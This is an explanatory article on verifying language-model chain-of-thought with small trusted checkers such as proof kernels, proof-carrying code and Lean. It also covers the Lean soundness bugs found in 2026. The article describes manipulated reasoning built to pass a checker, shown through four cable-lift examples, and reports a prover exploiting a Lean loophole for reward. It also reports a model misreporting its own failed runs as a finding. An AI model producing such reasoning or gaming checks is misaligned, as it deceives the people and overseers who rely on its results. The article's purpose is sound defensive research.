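# Checking Chain-of-Thought Steps with Small Trusted Verifiers

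## Reasoning written by a model and the problem of checking it

Checking chain-of-thought steps with a small trusted verifier is a proposed way to rely on a language model's conclusions without having to rely on the model itself. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. Most current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before or alongside an answer, and this reasoning is called the chain of thought. The proposal comes from mathematics, where proofs can be written as code in proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. Any program may search for a proof, but acceptance depends only on a check by one small component, the kernel. The hope is that the same division of labour can protect people who read arguments in prose.

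A chain of thought consists of steps, each drawing a claim from earlier claims or from premises. The model that writes the chain is the reasoner, and whatever accepts or rejects a step is the checker. The checker may be a kernel, a solver (a program such as Z3 that decides whether logical formulas are consistent or entail one another), or a process reward model (a model trained to score steps). The rules for human graders in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a collection of advanced proofs for testing models, give a usable standard for a good step. It must be correct in itself and follow from what came before, from an assumption the proof states, or from a known result whose conditions hold. The graders also see assessments written by models, which they are instructed not to trust by default.

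Checking an answer is much easier than checking the reasoning behind it. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built an automatic grader that compares a model's final answer with the known one, on problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. It disagreed with human graders on 9 of 800 answers. But a model can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and guessing an answer is often easier than deriving it. xAI's Grok 4 answered 73.1% of the short-answer problems correctly but earned only 46.7% of the points on a set of proof problems that excluded the hardest level. The two sets contain different problems, so the gap is at best a rough measure. Often there is no answer to compare. As Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeanPRM*, a proof has none, because its correctness depends entirely on whether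 each step follows from the ones before. Someone who asks a model whether a crane may lift a load also has no answer to compare, since they are asking because they don't know.

### Why the reasoner is a poor judge of its own work

The obvious candidate for a checker is the reasoner itself or a similar model, which could work because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this idea to psychology, which distinguishes recognition from recall, and to computer science, where the P versus NP question concerns the difference between finding a solution and checking one. A completed sudoku is quick to check because the rules fix exactly what to look for, but a page of prose has no such procedure. According to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), formal proofs are easy to check because each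 step has a single precise meaning and the whole proof divides into self-contained parts. The paper adds that most proofs, particularly those by AI systems, have neither property. *The Future of Facts* also cites work in which models generate better than they verify.

Luong and colleagues measured grading directly. Their test holds 1,000 proposed solutions to olympiad problems, each marked by a human expert. The model sees only the problem and the solution, and must classify the solution as correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. Gemini Deep Think, the Google DeepMind system that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad, chose the expert's class 50.2% of the time. The best score, by OpenAI's o3, was 54.0%. The four classes are of roughly equal size, so guessing would score about 25%. Barkallah and colleagues repeat the figure for Gemini without mentioning the four classes,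 which makes it look no better than chance. The score also counts all errors equally, so mistaking a partial solution for an incorrect one loses as much as mistaking it for a correct one. Still, Gemini agreed with the expert on only about half of the solutions, although it earned 65.7% of the available points when it wrote its own proofs for the same pool of problems.

An automatic grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro looked much stronger when it also had a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its average marks for 14 models correlated with the experts' marks at 0.93 on the harder problems. However, averaging over thirty problems smooths out individual misjudgements, which doesn't help a reader who wants to rely on one particular argument. Luong and colleagues recommend using the grader alongside human marking, because it sometimes missed high-level logical errors or marked down correct but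 unconventional solutions.

Graders have improved since. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave four commercial models from 2026 nearly all of the same solutions and the simpler task of judging whether each was fully correct. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on correct and faulty solutions, so that guessing scores 50%. Scores ranged from 80.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 85.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, which still leaves roughly one misjudgement in every five to seven. The effect of a misjudgement depends on its kind. Precision is the share of flagged errors that are real, and a checker with low precision wastes the reader's time. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags. When it is low, bad arguments get through, and one missed error is enough to support a false conclusion.

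Does a model that gets better at solving problems get better at grading as a matter of course? Training experiments on small models suggest that it need not. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a model of four billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, and its accuracy on final answers rose from 30.0% to 47.5%. Its accuracy at labelling the steps of proofs stayed where it was, at about 48%, and on four other tests of checking it got slightly worse. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, ran a similar comparison on three sizes of the model Qwen2.5, with these results for judging another model's solutions:

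| Model size | Before training | After training to solve | After training to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The largest of the three models improved at checking almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to check, so the two skills are not always separate. Training to check improved solving about as much as training to solve did. If checking is partly a skill of its own, a checker need not match the reasoner at solving. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that smaller models came within about 10% of the balanced accuracy of frontier models, although their verdicts varied more from run to run.

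A model that checks its own chain is further handicapped by using the same learned weights that produced the error. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that models accept their own answers more readily than other models' answers, and that on average the gap is larger when the answer is wrong. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a similar problem in a trial at the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

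Different models also tend to make errors on the same proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four commercial models on 200 proofs. Each model labelled every step correctly in 72% to 80% of the proofs, and all four made errors on the same 26. If their errors had been independent, all four would have failed together on fewer than one proof on average. Some of the overlap surely reflects proofs that are hard for any grader. Some may reflect faults in the answer key, which an automatic pipeline produced. In an audit of that pipeline, a judge model found that 13 of 30 steps flagged as unjustified assumptions were sound. The judge was Claude Opus 5, one of the four models under test, so the audit has the same weakness it was meant to investigate. Even with a generous allowance for both explanations, a second model's agreement is much weaker evidence than a second independent opinion.

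It is harder to establish whether models also favour their own output as such, beyond sharing its errors. A judge may pick its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated this uncertainty from self-preference by swapping the judge's wrong answer for another model's wrong answer to the same question and comparing the votes. Across reproductions of four earlier experiments, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Some bias survived the correction, mostly in older models, since those were the ones tested. The newer *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human raters, subtracted any excess preference that six unrelated judges showed for the same generator, and still found self-preference in most pairs of related judge and generator. The task seems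 to matter a great deal. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found the bias stronger or more frequent in open-ended writing and in explanation, which is a concern here because a chain of thought is an explanation. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little of it where a model revised text against instructions that a program could verify.

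Giving the chain to a different model helps less than it should, because the chain itself sways whoever reads it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that the presence of a reasoning chain misled judges about whether an answer was right, even when the judge was a separate model. Length may add to the effect. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) had Qwen3-8B choose between an answer it had reached midway through its reasoning and a different one it had reached at the end, without labels and in balanced order. It chose the later answer in more than 95% of cases, and it rarely chose the earlier one even when the earlier one was correct.

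### Manipulated reasoning

Besides making honest errors, a model can produce manipulated reasoning, which is shaped to win acceptance for a conclusion it does not support. This can be deliberate, but it can also result from training that rewards a model whenever a grader approves, because work with flaws the grader misses earns the same reward as good work. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which describes a system for writing olympiad proofs, treats a difference between automatic and human marks as a possible sign that something similar has happened within a single session.

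The rest of the discussion uses a small example, in which a source document gives the facts and rules for a lift. The lift uses four cables, each of which is rated at 40 kN (kilonewtons, a unit of force) and breaks at 60 kN. One cable has a kink, and a kinked cable counts at half its rating. The load weighs 120 kN. The lift is permitted if and only if the total rated capacity is at least 1.25 times the load.

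The threshold is therefore 1.25 × 120 = 150 kN. Three sound cables and one kinked one give 3 × 40 + 20 = 140 kN, which falls short, and the lift is not permitted. Here are four ways for a chain of thought to reach "permitted" instead:

| Manipulation | What the chain of thought does | Total it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| False arithmetic | Uses the right figures and writes 3 × 40 + 20 = 160 | 160 kN |
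| Invented premise | Asserts that the kink rule does not cover these cables, then computes 4 × 40 | 160 kN |
| Switched meaning | Uses breaking strength as though it were the rating: 3 × 60 + 30 | 210 kN |
| Omission | Never mentions the kink and computes 4 × 40 | 160 kN |

A calculator can catch the false sum but not the other errors, because their arithmetic is correct. With the invented premise, "permitted" follows from what the text states, but the source contains no such exemption. The switched meaning relies on a correct figure, 60 kN, that measures something else. The omission is perhaps the hardest to catch, because every figure it cites appears in the source and the error is a missing sentence.

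A tired engineer could make any of these errors by accident, and a checker does not need to know whether they were accidental. Accidental errors occur more or less anywhere, including where they are easy to see or harmless. But when there is pressure to get the reasoning accepted, errors concentrate where the checker is weakest. The checker's average accuracy on accidental errors may then be a poor guide to how well it will perform.

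### The argument for a small trusted checker

If neither the reasoner nor its peers can be the judge, the alternative is a checker simple enough for people to trust on other grounds. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The checker is sound: it accepts a conclusion only if that conclusion follows from the stated premises.
2. The translation is faithful: each step that reaches the checker means what the corresponding step in the chain of thought means.
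3. The premises are acceptable to the reader, and complete enough that no missing fact would overturn the conclusion.
4. The conclusion that the checker accepts is the conclusion on which the reader relies.
5. Therefore the reader can rely on the conclusion, however incompetent or manipulative the reasoner may be.

The first four are premises, and the fifth is supposed to follow from them. The argument is attractive because none of the premises assumes anything good about the reasoner, but together they assume a good deal about other things.

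A sound checker must never accept a false sum such as 3 × 40 + 20 = 160. Adding correctly on ordinary inputs is not enough, because an unusual input or a defect in the surrounding software could still get the false sum accepted. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the checker's acceptances to be reliable, and the main argument for a small checker is that it keeps this base small enough to inspect.

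A faithful formal translation must represent rating and breaking strength as separate quantities, so that a step that switches from one to the other has no support. If the translator instead uses a single quantity called "capacity" and sets it to 60, the checker will derive 210 without finding an error.

The requirement on premises has to exclude both the invented exemption and the missing kink. A checker can catch the exemption by comparing the statements in the chain with the source. To notice that the kink is missing, the checker has to know which facts in the source are relevant.

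A gap remains between what the checker verifies and what the user relies on. Suppose the checker accepts "if no cable has a kink, the lift is permitted", but the summary on the crane operator's screen reads "lift permitted, reasoning verified". Even if the checker is sound, the translation is exact and the conditional is true, the operator is relying on an unconditional claim that nothing has checked. Requiring the summary to state the conclusion the checker accepted, including its condition, would close this gap. It would not show whether the written reasoning actually produced the model's answer, and the argument as stated takes no position on that.

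## How proof assistants separate finding a proof from checking it

A formal proof is a sequence of small steps, each of which must follow a short, fixed list of rules. Checking a step against the rules is mechanical, but choosing which step to take next is much harder, and people and programs can spend months on it. Proof assistants have two classic ways of separating the search from the checking. One keeps only the theorem once the search is over, while the other also keeps the complete proof.

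### Theorems that only the rules can create

The first design comes from the British computer scientist Robin Milner. His 1972 proof checker, Stanford LCF (short for Logic for Computable Functions), built a data structure for every proof as the user worked. These structures could take up a lot of memory, as Gordon recounts in *From LCF to HOL*. The laboratory's computer could address little more than one megabyte, and dozens of researchers shared it, according to Paulson (2022) in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*. From about 1973, Milner led work in Edinburgh on a successor that discarded the proofs and kept only the result of each step.

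Because Edinburgh LCF did not keep proofs, it needed another way to ensure that every stored "theorem" had been proved. Milner made theorems a protected type of data. Any code can create a number or a piece of text, but only a few functions, the axioms and inference rules of the logic, could create a theorem. Milner and his colleagues designed a programming language, ML, that enforced this restriction. The preface to their 1979 book, which Paulson (2012) quotes in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*, states that however complex the procedures a user defines, "all values of type thm must be theorems".

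A kernel of this kind can be very short. The one below follows the pattern in *LCF-style Natural Deduction* (Pressey, 2022) and handles only reasoning with "if … then", written as an arrow.

```
protected type Theorem(premises, conclusion)  # only these rules can build one

assume(A):
    return Theorem({A}, A)

modus_ponens(s: Theorem, t: Theorem):
    require s.conclusion has the form A → B, and t.conclusion = A
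    return Theorem(s.premises ∪ t.premises, B)

imp_intro(A, t: Theorem):
    return Theorem(t.premises − {A}, A → t.conclusion)
```

The first rule, `assume`, allows any supposition but records it as a premise. `modus_ponens` takes a theorem of the form "if A then B" and a theorem A, and returns B with the premises of both theorems. `imp_intro` moves a premise into the conclusion. If B follows from A and some other premises, then "if A then B" follows from the other premises alone.

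Take the lift from the earlier example. Let p be "a cable has a kink", q "that cable counts at half its rating" and r "the total falls below 150 kN". Eight calls to the kernel prove that if p leads to q, and q leads to r, then p leads to r:

| Line | Call | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `assume(p → q)` | p → q | p → q |
| 2 | `assume(q → r)` | q → r | q → r |
| 3 | `assume(p)` | p | p |
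| 4 | `modus_ponens(1, 3)` | p → q, p | q |
| 5 | `modus_ponens(2, 4)` | p → q, q → r, p | r |
| 6 | `imp_intro(p, 5)` | p → q, q → r | p → r |
| 7 | `imp_intro(q → r, 6)` | p → q | (q → r) → (p → r) |
| 8 | `imp_intro(p → q, 7)` | none | (p → q) → ((q → r) → (p → r)) |

Line 8 has no premises left, so it holds whatever p, q and r stand for.

Suppose someone wants to forge a theorem by getting the kernel to produce r with no premises. Calling `Theorem({}, r)` directly fails because the programming language lets only the three rules build such a value. Calling `modus_ponens` on lines 2 and 3 also fails, since line 2 needs q and line 3 supplies p. Calling `assume(r)` works, but the result lists r as a premise, so it means only that r follows from r. Removing that premise with `imp_intro` gives r → r, which is true but doesn't prove r.

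All of this works only if the protected type can't be tampered with. Pressey observes that in a language such as Python the protection is voluntary, and that on a real computer someone with a debugger can probably always alter a few bytes. He therefore claims only that a value is a theorem if it was built using nothing but the rules.

### What acceptance guarantees

The guarantee is soundness. If the kernel accepts a conclusion from a set of premises, then the conclusion is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. For the toy kernel the proof takes only a few lines:

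- `assume` returns A from the premise A, which is trivially safe.
- With `modus_ponens`, if the premises of both theorems are true, then "if A then B" and A are both true, and so B is.
- With `imp_intro`, suppose the remaining premises are true. If A is true as well, then so is B. If A is false, "if A then B" counts as true in this logic anyway.

Every theorem comes from finitely many calls to these rules, and each call preserves the property, so every theorem has it. This is true whether the calls were chosen by a careful logician, a language model or a program that calls rules at random. The guarantee depends on the software carrying out the rules as written, and real kernels have had bugs.

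Users can also build on such a kernel without weakening it. To avoid writing out lines 3 to 6 each time, a user can write a function that takes lines 1 and 2 and returns line 6. If the function contains a mistake, it may crash or return a different theorem from the one the user wanted, but it cannot return a false one, because it has to use the same three rules. Harrison (2001), in *The LCF Approach to Theorem Proving*, counts this among the main advantages of the design. Milner used the word "tactic" for a procedure that works backwards from a goal and splits it into easier subgoals, and users of proof assistants still do.

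### Keeping the proof for someone else to check

The other design keeps the whole proof. Its standard is the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. Paulson quotes Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk's definition, under which a proof assistant meets the criterion if a small program can check its proofs independently. The program checks the proof object, which is the full construction in terms of the basic rules, rather than the script that the user typed.

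The table above is almost a proof object. Given only the column of calls, a checker can recompute the premises and conclusions line by line and compare the last line with the claimed theorem. Pressey notes that such a checker needs no protected type, because it treats the proof as plain data and runs no outside code.

Proof objects can run to several megabytes, and Paulson, who prefers the LCF design, says that it is still not difficult to run out of memory. LCF avoids storing proofs but leaves no certificate behind, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel that ran at the time. Under the de Bruijn criterion, a sceptic can write their own checker and then has to trust only that checker and the logic. Isabelle follows the LCF design, while Rocq and Lean produce proof objects. Proof objects seem better suited to checking an untrusted reasoner, because the reasoner can run on someone else's computer,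 with any software, and send only the finished proof.

### Why finding is hard and checking is cheap

Checking the eight lines above takes eight rule applications, but finding them also requires choices. After the three assumptions, there are nine ways to apply `modus_ponens` to the existing lines, and only one succeeds. Nine is few enough to try, but whoever wrote the proof also had to choose the assumptions from infinitely many formulas. A program can always work out whether a formula is provable in a logic as simple as this one, but no general procedure can do this for the logics people use for mathematics.

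*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a large collaboration that separated finding proofs from checking them. The participants took 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x, and asked whether each law implies each of the others, which gave 22,028,942 questions. Volunteers and many automated provers worked on them from September 2024 to April 2025, and Lean checked every answer. General methods settled most questions quickly, but the hardest took several months, and its final proof needed just over 4,000 lines of Lean code. Earlier online collaborations had relied on human moderators to review contributions, which would have been impractical at this scale. Because Lean checked the proofs, nobody had to assess a contributor's competence before using their work.

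Checking is fast even for very large bodies of proof. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, holds more than 270,000 theorems by more than 750 contributors (de Moura, 2026, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*). The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, measures how long each one takes to check the whole library. In late November 2026, the official kernel took 33.7 minutes of standardised processor time, and the fastest independent checker took 63 seconds.

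Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, make the division of labour precise in a result they call Proposer Independence. Let a be a statement, w a candidate proof, and R(a, w) the test of whether w proves a, which a program can always complete in finitely many steps. A proposer, which may be a language model, supplies candidates one after another up to some budget. A loop tests each candidate, answers "yes" at the first that passes, and answers "no" if none does. Then:

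- Every "yes" is correct, and the candidate that passed is the proof.
- If no program can decide which statements have proofs, the loop wrongly answers "no" to infinitely many statements that do have one.
- If the loop has no budget and the proposer eventually tries every candidate, the loop finds a proof of every provable statement and runs forever on all the others.

The first point follows almost directly from how the loop works. The second can be proved by contradiction. If there were only finitely many wrong answers, a programmer could list them in a table and use it to correct the loop. The corrected loop would then decide which statements have proofs, which by assumption no program can do. Neither argument assumes anything about the proposer except that it is computable. A better proposer therefore finds more proofs within a given budget, but it does not change what acceptance means.

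When the kernel rejects a model's argument, the reader learns only that this argument fails, and the conclusion may still be true. Showing that the lift is not permitted requires a separate proof, which is easy here because 140 is less than 150.

Kang and Kim add the condition that the formal system must be fixed before the statement is chosen, because anyone who can pick the axioms afterwards can derive whatever they like. This condition matters a great deal outside mathematics. Mathematicians usually meet it without thinking, because they share their axioms and most of their definitions. In a chain of thought, the same model may supply the reasoning, the premises and the definitions, and Proposer Independence then covers the reasoning but not the premises or definitions.

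### The layers of Lean

Most of Lean's code is on the untrusted side. A user or a model writes a script of tactics. Software called the elaborator fills in what the script leaves implicit, and the tactics produce a proof term, which is Lean's form of proof object. In Lean a statement is a type and a proof is a value of that type, so the kernel checks the proof term by working out its type and comparing it with the statement the user claims to have proved.

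De Moura, Lean's chief architect, gives a small example of a failed proof. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. Someone who tries to prove that 3 is odd using k = 2 has to show that 3 = 5, so Lean rejects the proof. The right choice is k = 1.

*Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that tactics need no trust because they only propose terms for the kernel to check. They may even break Lean's own rules. For example, the proof-search library Aesop contains definitions that the kernel would reject in a proof, but this is harmless because the definitions are used only in the search and never appear in the resulting proofs. The elaborator needs more care because it also translates the theorem's statement, and a mistake there could leave the kernel checking a correct proof of a different statement. Users who export a proof and run a separate checker on the file no longer have to trust Lean's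 own software. The separate checker prints the statements it has checked so that users can compare them with what they meant.

Lean's kernel is small only compared with the code around it. In *Trusted codebase size*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn replied to Dvořák (2025) with a rough estimate of 20,000 lines of code for the official kernel and 6,000 to 8,000 lines for each of two independent ones, including the code that displays formulas. Lean's kernel is much longer than the eight-line toy kernel because it has to handle functions, user-defined data types and fast arithmetic on large numbers, while the toy kernel's logic can express almost nothing. Mathlib has more than 2.2 million lines, and nobody has to trust the tactics that helped to produce them.

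Several thousand lines are still too many for most people to inspect, which is one reason for having more than one kernel. A false proof that exploits a bug in one kernel will probably fail in one written by someone else. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presents a kernel written in Lean, which checks all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official one. In late November 2026 the Arena listed 36 entries, in languages from Rust to COBOL, although some were variants of the same program and not all could check Mathlib.

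How much of this a user needs depends on where the proof comes from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. For the most serious cases, it recommends the tool comparator. The user writes the statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, has one or more kernels check it, and confirms that it proves the theorem in the trusted file. The proposer therefore controls only the proof, a restriction very close to the one that Kang and Kim impose.

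### Certificates from strangers: proof-carrying code

The same pattern has worked outside mathematics since the 1990s. An operating system may gain speed by running a user's program inside its own core, but a faulty or hostile program there can damage the rest of the system. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the operating system publish a safety policy and that each program come with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. Necula developed the method in more detail in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997).

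The producer and the host each compute a logical formula from the program's code that is provable only if the program is safe. The producer has to find the proof, which may be slow and may need human help. The host only checks it. Because the host also computes the formula, a producer cannot attach a proof about some other, harmless program. Necula points out that if somebody alters the code or the proof, validation usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is safe too. The host therefore doesn't have to trust the producer. A simple version of the proof checker takes only a couple of pages of code.

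A recent descendant runs inside Linux, which lets users load small programs, in a format called eBPF, into its core. A built-in analyser must first establish that each program is safe, and it sometimes rejects safe ones. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes n bytes at the start of an 800-byte buffer, then at most 800 − n bytes after them. The second write can never pass byte 800, because n + (800 − n) = 800. But the analyser tracks each quantity only as a range. It calculates that the second write starts between 0 and 800 and has a length between 0 and 800, so the write could end at byte 1,600, and it rejects the program.

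With proof-carrying code, Linux can leave the search for a proof to an untrusted solver outside the core. Linux generates the condition that would make the program unsafe, which in the example is that the write ends beyond byte 800. The solver then looks for a proof that this is impossible. The proof for the example has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. It shows that the write ends at exactly byte 800, which contradicts the assumption that it ends later. Keel, the checker, goes through the steps and accepts the proof only if the unsafe condition is impossible.

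Cai and colleagues assume that an attacker has complete control of the certificate. Keel therefore limits each check's time and memory in proportion to the size of the input, so that nobody can stall the system with an enormous false proof. Keel replaces an earlier checker of about 5,000 lines, in which Cai and colleagues had found 13 bugs, and comes with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness. That proof still relies on other parts, including the analyser that writes down the unsafe condition and the compiler that builds Keel.

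### The cable example under a kernel

In both of these systems the host states what needs proving. Now take the lift again, and suppose instead that the reasoner supplies everything: facts, definitions, rules and proof. The toy kernel cannot do arithmetic, so the job needs a kernel such as Lean's, which can. The four manipulations then fare as follows:

| Manipulation | What the kernel receives | Result |
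|---|---|---|
| False arithmetic | The correct facts and rules, and a step claiming that 3 × 40 + 20 = 160 | Rejected, because the sum is 140 |
| Invented premise | An extra premise that the kink rule does not cover these cables | Accepted: 4 × 40 = 160, which is at least 150 |
| Switched meaning | A definition that sets the rating of a sound cable to 60 kN | Accepted: 3 × 60 + 30 = 210, which is at least 150 |
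| Omission | No mention of a kink, and a rule that the total is the number of cables times the rating | Accepted: 4 × 40 = 160, which is at least 150 |

The kernel's three acceptances are correct. According to the Lean Language Reference, acceptance means that the proof follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms declared in the file and its imports, and it does in each case. The kernel would even accept a proof that used the false sum "3 × 40 + 20 = 160" if the reasoner entered it as a premise, because the proof would then show only that the lift is permitted if the sum is true.

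Some of these manipulations are easier for a reader to find than others. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so an exemption that the reasoner declared as an axiom would appear by name in a short list. A definition that sets the rating to 60 would not be listed, because it is not an axiom. To catch it, the reader would have to open the definition and know that 60 kN is the breaking strength. The missing kink could not be found by reading the Lean code, because it does not appear there.

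The wording of the rule for the total determines whether the omission can pass. If the rule counts a cable at its full rating only when it has no kink, the proof cannot reach 160 without a premise that none of the four cables has one. The omission then becomes a false statement that a reader can check against the source. A reasoner that writes its own rules has no reason to choose this version. Someone else could write the facts, the definitions and the permission rule in advance, as with the unsafe condition in Linux, and let the model supply only the proof. All four manipulations would then fail, if that person read the source document correctly and left nothing out.

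## Errors in the checker itself

In the lift example, the kernel rejected the false sum 3 × 40 + 20 = 160 because its rules and arithmetic worked as intended. The argument for a small trusted checker depends on this always being true. During 2026, people using AI models found a series of cases in which a checker's rules or arithmetic failed.

A soundness bug lets a proof system accept a proof of False, which should be unprovable, and every other statement can then be proved from it. Suppose a faulty kernel accepts 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by 10 gives 0 = 10, and adding 140 gives 140 = 150. The capacity of the damaged lift then equals the threshold, so the lift is permitted, and every step after 0 = 1 is valid. The same kernel would still prove that 140 is less than 150, and therefore that the lift is not permitted. Any contradiction has this effect, because if P is true, then "P or Q"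 is true for any Q, and if P is also false, Q must be true.

A bug in the kernel can let an invalid proof pass only if the proof uses the faulty part. Ordinary proofs rarely do, so the danger comes from proofs that a person or a model has constructed to use that part.

### The bugs of 2026

In March, Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 use tips from experts to look for proofs of False in several checkers. The model found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda (an independent Lean kernel written in Rust), and one in Lean4Lean. It found none in Lean's official kernel, though one was found there soon afterward.

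On 22 July the Lean team released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that only a malicious metaprogram (code that runs inside Lean and builds definitions or proofs) could exploit it. The metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug added little to what an attacker could do.

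The next error was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof had no gaps marked as unproved, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False. The Lean team posted a fix within an hour and released it the same day.

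De Moura's account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, excerpted by skybrian, traces the false proof to two unrelated faults. When the official kernel processed certain nested data types, it dropped some of their arguments without checking them. Nanoda did check those arguments, but the old version missed a different kind of error. The false proof put an expression that the old nanoda would accept in an argument that the official kernel did not check. Nanoda was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. The Lean developer Joachim Breitner suggested that models had simply become strong enough to find bugs like this one.

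More followed in August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists three further soundness bugs and one possible one, besides the two from July. Then Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported another three, which he had found with the company's internal models. Lean fixed them on 21 August, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes them in the notes for the September release:

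- To save time, the kernel stored the results of its equality checks and combined them. After confirming a = b and b = c, it would accept a = c even where its direct test would not have done so. Its answers therefore depended on the order of the questions, and a crafted input could use the inconsistency to derive False.
- When the kernel could not tell whether something was a proposition, it answered "no" instead of rejecting the input, and so skipped a safeguard.
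- Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean is running, keeps a count of how many places use each object. If the count grew too large, it wrapped around and corrupted the memory. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could turn this into a proof of False.

All three need deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly when someone checks a stranger's proof rather than their own. The August release also dealt with a weakness outside Lean's code. Lean uses a library called GMP for arithmetic on very large numbers, so its trusted base had always included more than the kernel's own source code. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), older versions of GMP have bugs that can produce incorrect results in corner cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using one of those versions.

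### False proofs that never fooled the kernel

A proof system can also report success on a false proof when its kernel has made no mistake. This happened during the training of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model trained to write Lean proofs. In the version of Lean its developers used, one tactic could leave a gap in a proof without the usual warning. Lean then failed to record the theorem, and the kernel never received it. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three affected proofs among the published results. Asking Lean for each theorem's axioms would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have reported that the theorem did not exist. A standard tool for rechecking finished proofs with the kernel would have missed it, because there was no recorded proof to check.

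The model may not have meant to cheat, because its training rewarded a proof with an unreported gap as much as a complete one. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, expect provers trained this way to exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Exploiting such a gap is manipulated reasoning in the sense used here, and it arose from training pressure alone.

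Better-known loopholes can remain in test software for a long time. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, audited every compiled proof in their experiments. Some proofs by the smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had compiled and passed a text search for `sorry`, the word that marks an unproved gap in Lean, but still depended on the axiom that stands for such a gap. With 32 attempts per problem, the audit removed 4 apparent successes from plain sampling and 11 from a method that searched a tree of proof plans. With 128 attempts, it removed 8 and 19. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the difference to the tree search. They ran their tests on Lean 4.15.0, which is older than the version that fixed the front-end bug.

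Other failures come from options that widen the trusted base. The tactic `native_decide` settles a question by compiling and running a program, which is fast but requires the user to trust the whole compiler. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited that trust to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The theorem is true, but its full formal proof by Claude takes 13 million lines. The short version relied on a text function whose compiled code and logical definition gave different results for one extreme input. Lean could prove that the result was empty, the compiled program could "prove" that it wasn't, and anything followed from the contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of the theorem's axioms included an extra one that revealed the use of compiled code, but a user who looked only at the blue check marks would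 have missed it.

### What extra checkers add

Comparator, which checks a submitted proof against the theorem in the user's trusted file, closes many of these routes. It also rejects any axiom the user has not permitted, and users normally permit only Lean's standard three. Ammanamanchi and colleagues doubt that it would have stopped the DeepSeek loophole. However, Reservoir's *Comparator* documents steps that should have stopped it, because a theorem missing from the submission has no proof to check.

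Comparator's guarantee holds only if everything the trusted file imports is trustworthy and the user has not compiled the submission beforehand, since hostile code could have altered the trusted file. The software that isolates the build, the operating system and the hardware must also work, and at least one of the kernels must be correct. Comparator could stop the July bug that needed to share a process with the kernel, but not the Collatz bug.

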